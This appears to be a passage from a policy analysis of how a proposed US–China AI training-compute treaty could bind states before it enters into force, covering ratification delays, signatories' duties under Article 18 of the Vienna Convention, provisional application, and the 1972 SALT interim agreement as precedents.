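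Governments might encourage AI progress while a treaty awaits ratification, or at least not try very hard to stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union kept improving their missiles under a 1972 agreement that froze the number of launchers.

The longer the lag, the more a developer could do. Ten months is enough for a large training run, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Ten months is too short to plan and build a gigawatt data centre, but with START I's lag of more than three years, a company could build one and still have a year to train on it.

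We have no direct evidence that a pending AI treaty would speed developers up, because no treaty with limits like these has been pending. Developers may have little room to go faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a developer in a hurry could not easily buy more. In that case, delay would do harm mainly by prolonging the existing race, perhaps with a modest speedup at the end.

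Verification would get harder during the delay. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as sales do, then after a delay as long as New START's, more than half of the computing power inspectors had to find would have been sold since the signing. Some of those chips would be in places their makers did not intend. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with smugglers having moved about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes AI hardware more likely to spread and the chip supply chain more likely to become less concentrated.

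### Shifts in power between the parties

An agreement that suits both governments at signing may not suit them when it enters into force. A country that has pulled ahead may want better terms, while one that has fallen behind may fear that a cap would lock in its rival's advantage. Scholars of bargaining call this a commitment problem, because neither side can credibly promise that it will still want the deal once its position has changed.

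The American lead in AI is short compared with most ratification delays. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. New START took ten months to enter into force after it was signed. A government could therefore sign a treaty while ahead and be level or behind before it became binding. A lead that looked temporary could also widen in that time.

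Small differences in growth can open a wide gap in spending before a treaty enters into force. Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI. Two companies that spent the same amount at signing and then grew at those rates would be 27 percent apart after ten months. If the treaty took as long to enter into force as the chemical weapons treaty did, one would be spending 3.4 times as much as the other. Countries' totals probably change more smoothly than companies' do, but the same arithmetic applies.

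A low cap would reduce this problem without removing it. Both countries would face the same limit on new training, but each would keep the models and chips it had on the day the agreement took effect. A country that expected to improve its relative position before that day would therefore have a reason to ratify slowly.

### How far to trust the trends

The thousandfold figure for training compute is probably too high. Training runs have been growing twice as fast as chip sales, which can't continue indefinitely. For that to last 4.3 years, the chemical weapons treaty's lag, the largest run would have to use about twenty times its present share of the world's chips, or run for far longer. Epoch AI found that about a third of the growth since 2020 came from longer runs. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would roughly triple each year. Over the same lag it would then grow about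 110-fold, which is still enormous but a ninth of the figure in the table.

Chip sales have already slowed, from growth of about 6 times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times since.

Construction times also make the near future easier to predict. A gigawatt data centre takes almost as long to build as the median treaty in the previous section's main table took to enter into force. This means many of the largest sites that would open during a typical lag would already be planned or under construction at signing, so negotiators could take them into account. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

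Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. In February 2026, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is a reason to doubt the compute column of the table, but not a reason to worry less about delay. If models can improve without larger training runs, a cap on training compute does less to limit them, and slower growth in compute would not mean that a treaty had more time.

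Capability growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable part of compute budgets. The reports on METR's November results show no sign of a slowdown yet.

AI-assisted research could have the opposite effect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data at the company, which makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,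 so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Automated AI researchers may run into limits. Ho expects a shortage of compute to hold them back, though not to rule out a rapid feedback loop. According to another Epoch AI analysis, millions of virtual researchers would still struggle to divide up their work and recombine it. Current models also lack judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked some of them to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

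Even the speed-up METR estimates would matter for a treaty. If the capabilities index rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, New START's ten-month lag would allow as much progress as twenty months at the slower rate.

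## What signature alone requires of a state

A state that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it enters into force, but does not yet have to comply with it. For the example AI agreement, this would prohibit a few extreme acts but would not restrict most of what governments and developers now do.

### The rule

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed".

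The time limit applies only to states that have ratified, so a state that ratified promptly can eventually claim that the delay has released it, while a signatory that never ratifies keeps the duty indefinitely. The convention doesn't define an undue delay, so a government might well argue that two years is too long for a treaty about AI.

States can also back out after ratifying. In 2019, Malaysia withdrew its ratification of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, weeks before the statute would have taken effect for Malaysia. Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019) cite this case in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*.

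The duty begins at signature, so it does not cover conduct during negotiations. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that during talks on the nuclear test ban (CTBT), China and France announced that they needed to carry out more final tests. This strained the talks, but Article 18 did not apply because neither country had signed the treaty. AI developers could likewise rush to finish large training runs while diplomats were still negotiating the text.

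Article 18 would apply to both states leading the example agreement. China is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, but US officials have repeatedly accepted the Article 18 rule as customary law. *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (Bradley, 2007) lists State Department statements to that effect from 1971, 1979 and 2001.

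No court or tribunal has ever found a violation of Article 18, according to *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention* (Rydberg, 2024). Lawyers therefore have almost no rulings on what "defeat" means, and they disagree about it.

### What it takes to defeat a treaty

On the broadest reading, a signatory must obey the treaty's essential provisions straight away. Some lawyers took this view of the Chemical Weapons Convention, arguing that from 1993 its signatories already had to observe most of its basic bans, including those on developing and producing chemical weapons.

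Under this reading, ratification would add little to signature, and provisional application under Article 25 would be largely redundant. Bradley adds a constitutional objection. The US president signs treaties alone, so a broad duty would let a president commit the country to obligations that are supposed to need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

A narrower reading forbids only acts that would interfere with the treaty after ratification. In 1935 a Harvard research group proposed that signatories should not make anyone's performance of the treaty "impossible or more difficult". Bradley, working from the drafting history of Article 18, would forbid acts that substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or benefit from it, after ratification. Under this reading, if a treaty requires a state to return certain objects, the state must not destroy them before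 ratifying. Conduct that the state can stop once it has ratified does not defeat the treaty.

Arms build-ups are harder to classify. Suppose two countries agree to cut their weapons by a fixed percentage, and one secretly enlarges its arsenal before ratifying. It can still cut by that percentage, but it will end up with more weapons than its partner bargained for. Bradley calls this a "less certain" breach.

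Other lawyers judge a state's conduct by its motive. Hersch Lauterpacht, who worked on the Vienna Convention for the International Law Commission in the 1950s, wanted to prohibit bad-faith conduct "deliberately aimed at depriving the other party of the benefits" of the treaty. His example was a state that promises to cede territory and then, before ratifying, disposes of all the public property there. A bad-faith test covers some schemes that the other readings miss, but bad faith is hard to prove because governments rarely admit to it.

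*The Object and Purpose of a Treaty* (Jonas and Saunders, 2010) suggests that the rule should preserve the status quo at signature, so that legislatures can review the deal their governments negotiated. This makes sense for territory or missiles but is awkward for AI, where the status quo at signature would include training runs growing several-fold a year. It isn't obvious whether a developer who kept up that pace would be preserving the status quo or changing it.

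Bradley's reading fits the text best, because "defeat" is a strong word and the drafters could have written "comply with". But the readings differ less for arms control than for most subjects. Rydberg points out that breaking a core provision can destroy the reason for having a treaty, and in a ban on a weapon the core provision is almost the whole treaty.

### The United States as a signatory

The Senate rejected the CTBT in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. President Clinton, who had signed it three years earlier, said his signature still bound the United States unless a president erased it. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to several other signatories, including Russia and China, that the country would continue to respect "its obligations as a signatory". Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, replied that the vote had released the United States from any such obligations.

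Clinton had the stronger argument. Under Article 18 the duty lasts until the state makes clear that it will not join, and losing one vote does not make that clear, because a president may hope to win another. The duty's status became less clear in 2005, when Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to a senator that the United States "will not become a party" to the treaty. Still, Rydberg doubts that the American statements after the 1999 vote ended the duty, partly because the United States did not notify the depositary and stayed in the commission preparing for the treaty's entry into force.

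It is unsettled whether the duty forbids a nuclear test. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. A single test is a breach if signatories must obey the treaty's essential provisions, but if they must only avoid acts that would make the treaty pointless later, a state could test now and stop when it ratified. Jonas and Saunders think someone could reasonably believe the United States may conduct one test, or even ten, without defeating the treaty. The best reply is that one test could provoke others. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in August 2026 of reciprocal tests and an arms race, which would leave little of the treaty to ratify.

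The United States left no such doubt about the Rome Statute. Clinton signed it on 31 December 2000. On 6 May 2002, the Bush administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and so had "no legal obligations arising from its signature".

Bradley suggests that the administration feared having to hand over suspects or evidence to the court. It may also have worried about its plan to sign agreements in which other countries promised not to surrender Americans. On his narrow reading, the United States probably owed the court very little, and exaggerated claims about the duty may have helped push the administration to renounce the treaty. Supporters of an AI treaty could make the same mistake by insisting that signature requires full compliance.

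The Arms Trade Treaty followed a similar course. The United States signed it in September 2013. President Trump told the National Rifle Association's annual meeting in April 2019 that the country would abandon it, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. The UN received the formal letter that July.

The two letters suggest that American officials regard the duty as real, or at least as inconvenient enough to be worth ending. They also show how easily a government can end it. Article 18 has no notice period, and according to Rydberg the duty stops on the day the depositary receives the notice. A public declaration can also be enough. Russia renounced START II, a nuclear arms treaty that never entered into force, in a foreign ministry statement on 14 June 2002, the day after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. A government that wanted to start a forbidden training run could send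 its notice and start the run on the same day.

### Training runs, chips and data centres

Article 18 binds states, but private companies train most of the leading models, and this is the most basic difficulty in applying it to AI. International law generally does not treat a private company's conduct as an act of its government. A government could breach the duty by carrying out or commissioning a huge training run, but probably not by merely failing to stop a company from doing so.

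Signature might not give a president the power to stop the company either. Bradley doubts that Article 18 adds to the president's constitutional authority. As commander-in-chief, a president might be able to promise that the armed forces won't test a weapon, but stopping a private firm from using its own computers is a much bigger step. *The President's Unconstitutional Treatymaking* goes further, arguing that presidents act unconstitutionally whenever they take on this interim duty before the Senate has consented.

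The table below therefore assumes that the government itself acts after signing the example agreement but before it enters into force. No court has considered anything like these cases, so the entries are only the most natural application of each reading.

| Act | If signatories must obey essential provisions | If they must not spoil the treaty for later | If they must not act in bad faith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
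| Training run slightly above the cap | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on motive |
| Training run far larger than any before | Forbidden | Possibly forbidden | Depends on motive |
| Stockpiling chips | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if the aim is to hide them later |
| Building a data centre without declaring it | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if the aim is to evade inspection |
| Publishing a powerful model's weights | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Depends on motive |

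**Training runs.** If the agreement were in force, a run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would break its central provision, but it would hardly defeat the agreement. Dozens of models were probably above that limit already in mid-2025, and the MIRI draft can accommodate one more because it has a special rule for models that exist when it takes effect.

The answer depends on the size of the training run. The draft's purpose is to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and a signatory that trained a superintelligent system before ratifying would defeat that purpose on any sensible reading. But a model's abilities are hard to predict, so a government could start the run while sincerely denying that it was taking this risk.

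Stockpiling chips only partly resembles the arms build-up in Bradley's uncertain case. The example agreement requires states to declare their large clusters and let inspectors watch them, but it doesn't require them to cut their chip stocks, by a percentage or otherwise. A government could buy a million chips after signing, declare them all on time and still comply fully. Stockpiling would be easier to condemn if negotiators had set each country's quota according to what it owned at signing.

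The example agreement allows large data centres as long as governments declare them, and no declaration is due until after it enters into force. The Harvard group thought a state would defeat a treaty by building fortifications where it had promised not to, but the example agreement has no such ban. A government that disguised a site or put it underground would invite suspicion of bad faith. Proving bad faith would be hard, because inspectors would have no right to visit before the agreement was in force.

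**Model weights.** Publishing a model's weights is the one common act that a government can't take back, because nobody can recall the weights once anyone can download them. A government can declare hidden chips, open a data centre to inspectors or halt a training run that is under way. It can even delete a finished model if it controls every copy, although its rivals might not believe that it had.

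This would do lasting damage to the training cap, and it is the closest parallel in AI to destroying the objects that a treaty requires a state to return. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the largest cluster exempt from declaration could reach the draft's limit on further training of existing models, 10^23 FLOP, in about ten weeks. Anyone with the weights and such a cluster could then exceed the limit without appearing on any register.

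Even so, the argument is not conclusive. The example agreement doesn't prohibit publication, and many capable models are already public, so one more release might do little extra harm. The argument is much stronger for a model much more capable than any that people can already download.

### Which duties signature would secure

Signature would not oblige a state to make declarations, admit inspectors or fund the technical body, because Article 18 only requires signatories to refrain from certain acts. A signatory that did none of these three things would leave the agreement intact and able to enter into force later.

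Signature protects the training cap slightly better because the cap is a prohibition. It might stop a government from carrying out an extreme training run or releasing a frontier model's weights, but not from exceeding the cap by an ordinary margin. It also would not reliably restrain companies.

Negotiators could make the duty more useful by agreeing on what would breach it. When signing, the United States and China could state that certain acts would defeat the agreement, such as publishing the weights of any model trained above a given threshold. They could also promise to prevent companies under their jurisdiction from committing these acts. A government could still escape the duty by renouncing its signature, but it would have to do so openly, which would warn its partner.

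## Provisional application of a treaty before it enters into force

Governments that want more than the object-and-purpose duty can agree to provisional application, which makes all or part of a treaty legally binding on them while ratifications are pending. In 1992, this allowed foreign arms inspectors into Russia almost four months before the treaty providing for the inspections entered into force. The main weaknesses are that a government can usually withdraw at once, and that many constitutions make it hard for a government to accept new duties before its parliament has agreed.

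### Article 25 and the 2021 Guide

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, all or part of a treaty applies provisionally before entry into force if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless the states agree otherwise, a state can stop applying the treaty provisionally by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

The article leaves out a good deal, including how binding the duties are. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) addresses these omissions with twelve guidelines and a commentary. The Guide itself is not legally binding, but the commission considers most of it to describe existing law. Governments use provisional application fairly rarely. By 2016 the United Nations had registered 1,733 treaties subject to it, about 3 percent of the total. Most were bilateral, on subjects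 such as air transport and visas.

States usually agree on provisional application through a clause in the treaty itself, which can cover every signatory or let each one opt in or out. They can also conclude a separate treaty, which may be no more than an exchange of letters. A conference or an international organisation can adopt a resolution, as long as it reflects the agreement of the states concerned. A single state can also declare that it will apply the treaty provisionally, but under the Guide the other states must expressly accept the declaration. Every method except the treaty clause remains available after signing, so governments can still turn to provisional application if ratification stalls.

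Once provisional application begins, the states involved are legally bound to carry out the provisions it covers in good faith, unless they have agreed on a weaker effect. As with a treaty in force, a state that breaks a provision commits an internationally wrongful act and can't use its own domestic law as an excuse. Even if a government exceeded its constitutional powers in agreeing to provisional application, it can escape the obligation only if that constitutional violation was obvious to other states and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

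The International Law Commission distinguishes provisional application from entry into force, mainly because leaving is easier. The United States has likewise said at the UN that provisional application is legally binding but easier to end than a treaty in force. If a treaty has no exit clause but still permits withdrawal, the Vienna Convention requires twelve months' notice. The commission considered a similar rule for provisional application and decided against it, so a state's exit can take effect as soon as the others receive its notice. Leaving does not cancel rights and obligations that arose earlier. If one state commits a serious breach, another can suspend provisional application towards that state alone and continue it with the rest.

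Provisional application differs from both the duties that come with signature and political commitments. Suppose that, after signing the example agreement, a government trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap. Article 18 would probably allow the run, because it would not defeat the agreement. If the signatories were applying the cap provisionally, the run would breach international law, and the other states could demand that the government stop and make amends. If they had made only a political commitment, the run would break that commitment without breaching international law.

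### What arms control treaties applied early

Arms control negotiators have used provisional application for everything from a few administrative articles to a whole treaty.

| Treaty | Applied early | Held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), from November 1990 | Exchange of information, a consultative group, preparations for inspections | Limits on weapons, inspections |
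| CFE, from July 1992 | Everything | Nothing |
| Open Skies, from March 1992 | A consultative commission, rules on notifications and personnel | Compulsory observation flights |
| New START, from April 2010 | Selected provisions listed in its protocol | Weapons limits, the main data exchange, inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Syria in 2013 | The whole convention | Nothing |
| Landmine convention of 1997 (optional) | The ban on using, making, keeping and transferring mines | Destruction deadlines, reports, fact-finding missions |
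| Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 (optional) | Export bans and risk assessments | Record-keeping and reports |

The CFE Treaty is the most useful precedent because its members used provisional application on two very different scales. The treaty, signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons. The accompanying *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990) took effect at signature and was to last 12 months. The provisions it covered included the duty to exchange information about forces and some administrative paragraphs on inspections, but not the article that set the weapons limits or the one that gave states the right to inspect.

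Twelve months proved too short, so the parties extended the protocol by three months in November 1991 and by another five in February 1992, according to the Tractatenblad (1992), the Dutch government's treaty gazette. Meanwhile the Soviet Union had broken up, and the treaty now needed ratifications from eight of the new states as well as from everyone else. By mid-June 1992, 11 of the 29 states had still not completed the process. *The Last Crisis*, part of an official American history of the treaty, recounts how the American negotiator Ambassador Lynn Hansen realised that leaders would meet in Helsinki in July without a treaty in force and concluded, "We have to provisionally implement the whole treaty." The US government's treaty lawyers rejected the idea. Hansen argued with them and won, but he then needed approval from the president and key senators before raising it with other governments.

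On 10 July, all 29 states agreed to the *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992), under which they would apply every provision of the treaty for 120 days from 17 July. Many of the treaty's deadlines ran from entry into force. States would count these from 17 July instead, so that one country's late ratification could not delay everyone's weapons reductions.

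Inspections started straight away. A Canadian team arrived in Russia on 17 July, and the United States gave notice of its own inspection the same day. NATO members planned 251 inspections for the treaty's first 120 days. The treaty entered into force on 9 November, 115 days after provisional application began, so nearly all of those 120 days fell before entry into force.

This result is impressive, but the conditions were unusually favourable. By the time of the Helsinki meeting, 26 of the 29 governments had approved the treaty at home, and the other three had promised to do so soon. The United States had ratified the previous December. Full provisional application therefore covered only a short wait for the last few governments. It does not show that the American or Russian government would have admitted inspectors before its own legislature had voted.

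The Open Skies Treaty, which covers unarmed observation flights, took much longer to enter into force, and its signatories provisionally applied a much narrower set of provisions. From March 1992 they provisionally applied the articles on a consultative commission in Vienna, which worked on technical questions such as how to certify cameras. They did not apply the quotas that oblige a country to accept flights, so compulsory flights began only after the treaty entered into force in 2002, although some countries arranged practice flights with each other before then. The members had settled many of the technical details by 2002, which was useful but fell far short of verification.

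New START's negotiators were similarly cautious, even though inspections had already lapsed by the time they signed. Part of the treaty's protocol lists the provisions that applied provisionally, and it leaves out most of the verification system. According to a timeline from Defence IQ, a defence industry website, the two sides exchanged lists of inspectors within 25 days of entry into force and their databases within 45, and inspections could begin after 60. Provisional application therefore did not bring inspections back any sooner.

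Syria is the other case in which inspectors arrived before the treaty was binding. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. The convention would not bind Syria for another 30 days, but Syria declared that it would apply the convention provisionally until then. International inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October and began overseeing the destruction of equipment within a week.

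The legal basis was unclear, because the convention has no clause on provisional application and its negotiators had never discussed one. The organisation that administers the convention treated Syria's declaration as a request and forwarded it to the member states, none of which objected, according to the International Law Commission. But the commission's own guideline requires express acceptance, so its main example of a declaration does not quite fit its rule. Little depended on the declaration anyway, because the UN Security Council had ordered Syria to cooperate on 27 September, and Russia and the United States had already agreed on a timetable. Early legal obligations got inspectors in quickly, but international investigators later found that Syria had kept using chemical weapons.

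The landmine convention and the Arms Trade Treaty let each state decide on provisional application. A state can opt into the landmine ban early only when it ratifies or otherwise joins, so it can apply the ban while waiting for other countries to ratify, but not while its own ratification is pending. The Arms Trade Treaty also lets a state opt in when it signs, so a signatory can accept the treaty's export rules while its parliament is still considering ratification. An AI agreement should also let states opt in when they sign, since much of the expected delay would be in Washington.

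Governments generally agree readily to apply prohibitions and preparatory work early, but they usually delay inspections. An exception is a pair of agreements that the United States signed in 2004 with Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two countries whose flags many merchant ships fly. The agreements set up procedures for boarding and searching ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. In the clauses that the International Law Commission reproduces, both applied provisionally from the day of signature. But these were executive agreements, which the president could make without a Senate vote, and they mostly gave the United States access to other countries' ships, so it would be harder to get the United States to agree to inspections of American data centres.

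### Two lessons from trade and energy

Provisional application can last far longer than governments intend. In October 1947, 23 governments finished the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which cut tariffs and set rules for trade. They expected a new International Trade Organization to take it over. Eight of them, including the United States and the United Kingdom, began applying GATT provisionally on 1 January 1948. The US Congress never approved the organisation, and GATT never entered into force. Even so, it governed most world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, by which time it had 128 members.

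Governments could leave the GATT's provisional arrangement with only 60 days' notice. China's Nationalist government did so in 1950, but few others followed. This suggests that a provisional arrangement can last even when it is easy to leave, if its members benefit from it every day. An AI training cap would be less secure, because a government might gain most by leaving first, whereas each GATT member wanted access to the others' markets.

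GATT also had a limitation clause, under which members had to follow its main trade rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed. The clause let governments join without asking their legislatures to change any laws, but some of the exceptions lasted for decades. An old American law, for example, allowed extra duties on subsidised imports without the proof of harm to a domestic industry that GATT required. The United States kept applying it until a new agreement took effect in 1980.

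The Energy Charter Treaty shows how expensive a vague limitation clause can be. The treaty protects foreign investment in energy and lets investors take governments to arbitration. Russia signed it in 1994 and never ratified it. But under Article 45, each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally "to the extent that" doing so was not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations. Signatories could opt out of provisional application by declaration, but Russia made no such declaration.

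In the 2000s Russia pursued the oil company Yukos for huge tax debts and broke it up. Yukos's majority shareholders began arbitration in 2005, claiming that the government had expropriated them. Russia replied that it had never accepted arbitration of such disputes, because its law reserved them for Russian courts. The case depended on how to read the treaty's exception for inconsistency with domestic law. Russia argued that a signatory could skip any individual provision that conflicted with its law. The shareholders argued that the exception applied only if a country's law did not permit provisional application at all. Russian law permitted it, so on this reading the entire treaty applied.

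The arbitrators agreed with the shareholders in 2009 and awarded them about $50 billion in 2014. In 2016 a district court in The Hague adopted Russia's reading and set the awards aside. An appeal court restored them in 2020, holding that the clause excused a signatory only where its law ruled out applying a provision provisionally. A conflict between Russian law and a provision's content was not enough. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, by which time interest had raised the debt to more than $65 billion.

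Russia gave notice in 2009 that it would not join the treaty, but this did not affect claims about what it had done before then. For 20 years after a signatory leaves, the treaty also protects investments made during provisional application.

The appeal court's reading gives provisional application real legal force, but I think it is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "to the extent that".

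The dispute took twenty years, and drafters could have prevented most of it by requiring each signatory to list at the outset the provisions it could not apply.

### The constitutional objection

Provisional application lets a government bind its country to a treaty before the legislature has considered it. Where a constitution gives parliament a role in approving treaties, this looks like a way to bypass parliament. The United Nations' *Information concerning the practice of States*, a collection of governments' own accounts, shows that they differ widely on this issue.

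Australia told the UN in 2012 that provisional application "does not sit comfortably" with its treaty process. The government approves a treaty before signing it, and parliament then examines it before ratification. Provisional application would create binding duties before parliament had finished its examination. Australia therefore generally avoids it, with exceptions such as air services agreements. When there is a strong reason to act early, Australia may instead exchange a non-binding political undertaking with its treaty partner.

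Brazil's congress objected to Article 25, which covers provisional application, when it approved the Vienna Convention, so Brazil ratified with a reservation excluding the article. Belarus, by contrast, has applied treaties provisionally more than 200 times.

The United States told the UN in 2013 that it agrees to apply a treaty provision provisionally only after confirming that it can carry it out under domestic law. A president could therefore promise early action that existing statutes allow, but could not use provisional application to gain new power over AI companies.

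Provisional application can also end because the Senate does not approve the treaty. In 1994 the United States signed an agreement revising the deep-sea mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It applied the agreement provisionally and took part in the new seabed authority. The Senate never approved the convention, and American participation lapsed in November 1998.

The European Union routinely uses provisional application, especially for trade agreements that each member state must also ratify. Its governments can authorise it when they approve signature, usually for the parts that fall within the EU's own powers. For example, the EU and the United Kingdom signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021, because their existing arrangements were about to expire. The European Parliament did not vote on it until late April.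 In most large trade deals, the EU waits for Parliament's vote before provisional application begins, which is slower but easier to defend.

Supporters of provisional application usually give three replies to the constitutional objection. The first is a limitation clause, under which a government applies the treaty only as far as its existing law allows. This protects the legislature, but the other side may not know which obligations the government has accepted, as the Yukos case showed. The 2004 ship-boarding agreement between the United States and the Marshall Islands has a better version, in which each side promises to notify the other immediately of any constraints on provisional application.

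Another reply is to apply only the parts of the treaty the government can carry out by itself. The EU and Canada did this with their trade agreement, most of which has applied since September 2017. They left out most of its rules on investment protection, which also needed the consent of EU member states. Partial application is the most practical answer, though it tends to leave out the most controversial parts.

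The last way to answer the objection is to get parliament's consent before applying a treaty provisionally. Austria, whose constitution has no rules on the subject, applies EU treaties provisionally only after its parliament has approved them. Canada waits until any legislation it needs is in force. This answers the objection completely but loses much of the speed of provisional application. It still saves time when other countries are slow to ratify, as they were with the CFE Treaty.

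The International Law Commission partly agrees with the objectors. It describes provisional application as voluntary and warns against using it to bypass domestic procedures. But if a government agrees to provisional application without following those procedures, other states can usually hold it to the agreement. If an American president provisionally applied an AI training cap without the Senate's consent, that would depend on whether the constitutional violation was obvious. The Senate's role in treaties is well known, but presidents also make many binding agreements without it, so China could reasonably argue that it had no way to know this one required the Senate's consent.

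### A clause for the example agreement

A provisional application clause for the example agreement could borrow from these cases. In paraphrase, it might read:

1. From the date of signature, each signatory applies the provisions on an attached list until the agreement enters into force for it.
2. When signing, each signatory names any listed provision that its law prevents it from applying. It cannot later rely on a conflict with existing law that it did not name.
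3. Duties that need new legislation begin once the United States and China have both notified the depositary that the legislation is in force.
4. Deadlines that run from entry into force run instead from the date on which the relevant duty begins to apply.
5. Provisional application lasts for 12 months, and the signatories can extend it.
6. A signatory can leave on 60 days' written notice. It must continue to protect any confidential information it has received.

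The attached list would divide the four duties roughly as follows.

| Duty | Could start at signature | Would probably need domestic law first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training cap | Training runs by the government or under its contracts | Runs by private companies |
| Declarations | Government clusters, and private ones that existing powers cover | A complete register of private clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
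| Inspections | Lists of inspectors, equipment tests, visits to government sites and to companies that volunteer | Compulsory entry to private data centres |
| Technical body | Meetings, recruitment plans, technical standards | Regular funding, where the legislature must vote the money |

The first column would leave out private training runs, and therefore most frontier AI development. Declarations are the private-sector duty most likely to start early. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had tested in court whether the Act authorized this requirement. A similar order might support an early register of American clusters, but it would be a weak legal basis for banning a training run.

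China's government could probably impose the duties on its companies faster than the US government could. If each country did only what its law allowed, China might have to restrain its developers while American ones carried on, and it would be unlikely to accept that. The third paragraph therefore makes both countries start together. The drawback is that both must wait until the slower one is ready. The best way to avoid this delay would be for Congress to pass the necessary legislation before signature, so that the cap could apply to companies from the first day.

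The fourth paragraph, which follows the CFE document of 1992, would make the biggest difference to timing because the first declarations of government clusters would be due 120 days after signature, however long ratification took.

Compulsory inspections would be the hardest part of the treaty to apply provisionally, and the easiest to lose. Iran began applying stronger nuclear inspection rules provisionally in 2016 and stopped in 2021. The clause's 60-day notice period would at least give the other side some warning. Inspectors would keep whatever access they had during that time, which would be long enough to see whether anyone was preparing a large cluster for a prohibited run.

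## Time-limited interim agreements

An interim agreement preserves the status quo for a fixed period while governments negotiate a fuller one. It differs from provisional application, which applies a fully negotiated treaty before it enters into force. An interim agreement is smaller and self-contained, with its own duties, so governments can conclude one while the main talks continue. Without it, AI developers would be free to race during those talks.

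The weakness of interim agreements is their narrow coverage, because governments can agree quickly only on a few things that are easy to define and check. Whatever they leave out can keep growing. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972 and then added thousands of warheads.

### The 1972 freeze on missile launchers

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Interim Agreement* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with the ABM Treaty on missile defences. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, so people often call the Interim Agreement SALT I. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a "holding action" that limited competition in offensive weapons and gave negotiators more time. It was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner.

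The agreement limited launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles. After 1 July 1972, neither country could start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, though each could finish those already under construction. The agreement also capped the number of submarine launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land-based launchers, finished or under construction | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
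| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

A country could go above its starting level at sea only by retiring an equal number of older launchers, so neither country's total could rise. That left the Soviet Union with up to 2,358 launchers and the United States with 1,710.

The agreement does not list the numbers of land-based launchers. They come from a letter to the president from the Department of State (1972), and the Soviet number is an American estimate. Because the agreement only barred the two governments from starting to build more of these launchers, they could freeze them without first agreeing on how many there were.

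The agreement became legally binding on 3 October 1972, after Congress had approved it by joint resolution. But the delegations had already agreed in May that, from the day of signature, neither country would do anything the agreement would prohibit. This understanding would lapse if either government announced that it did not intend to complete its approval. It covered the whole 130-day wait and required much more than the object-and-purpose duty does.

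### Why the United States accepted lower numbers

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, needed to defend the unequal ceilings. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), attributed to his office, anticipated the charge that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority and suggested replying with a comparison to what would happen without an agreement.

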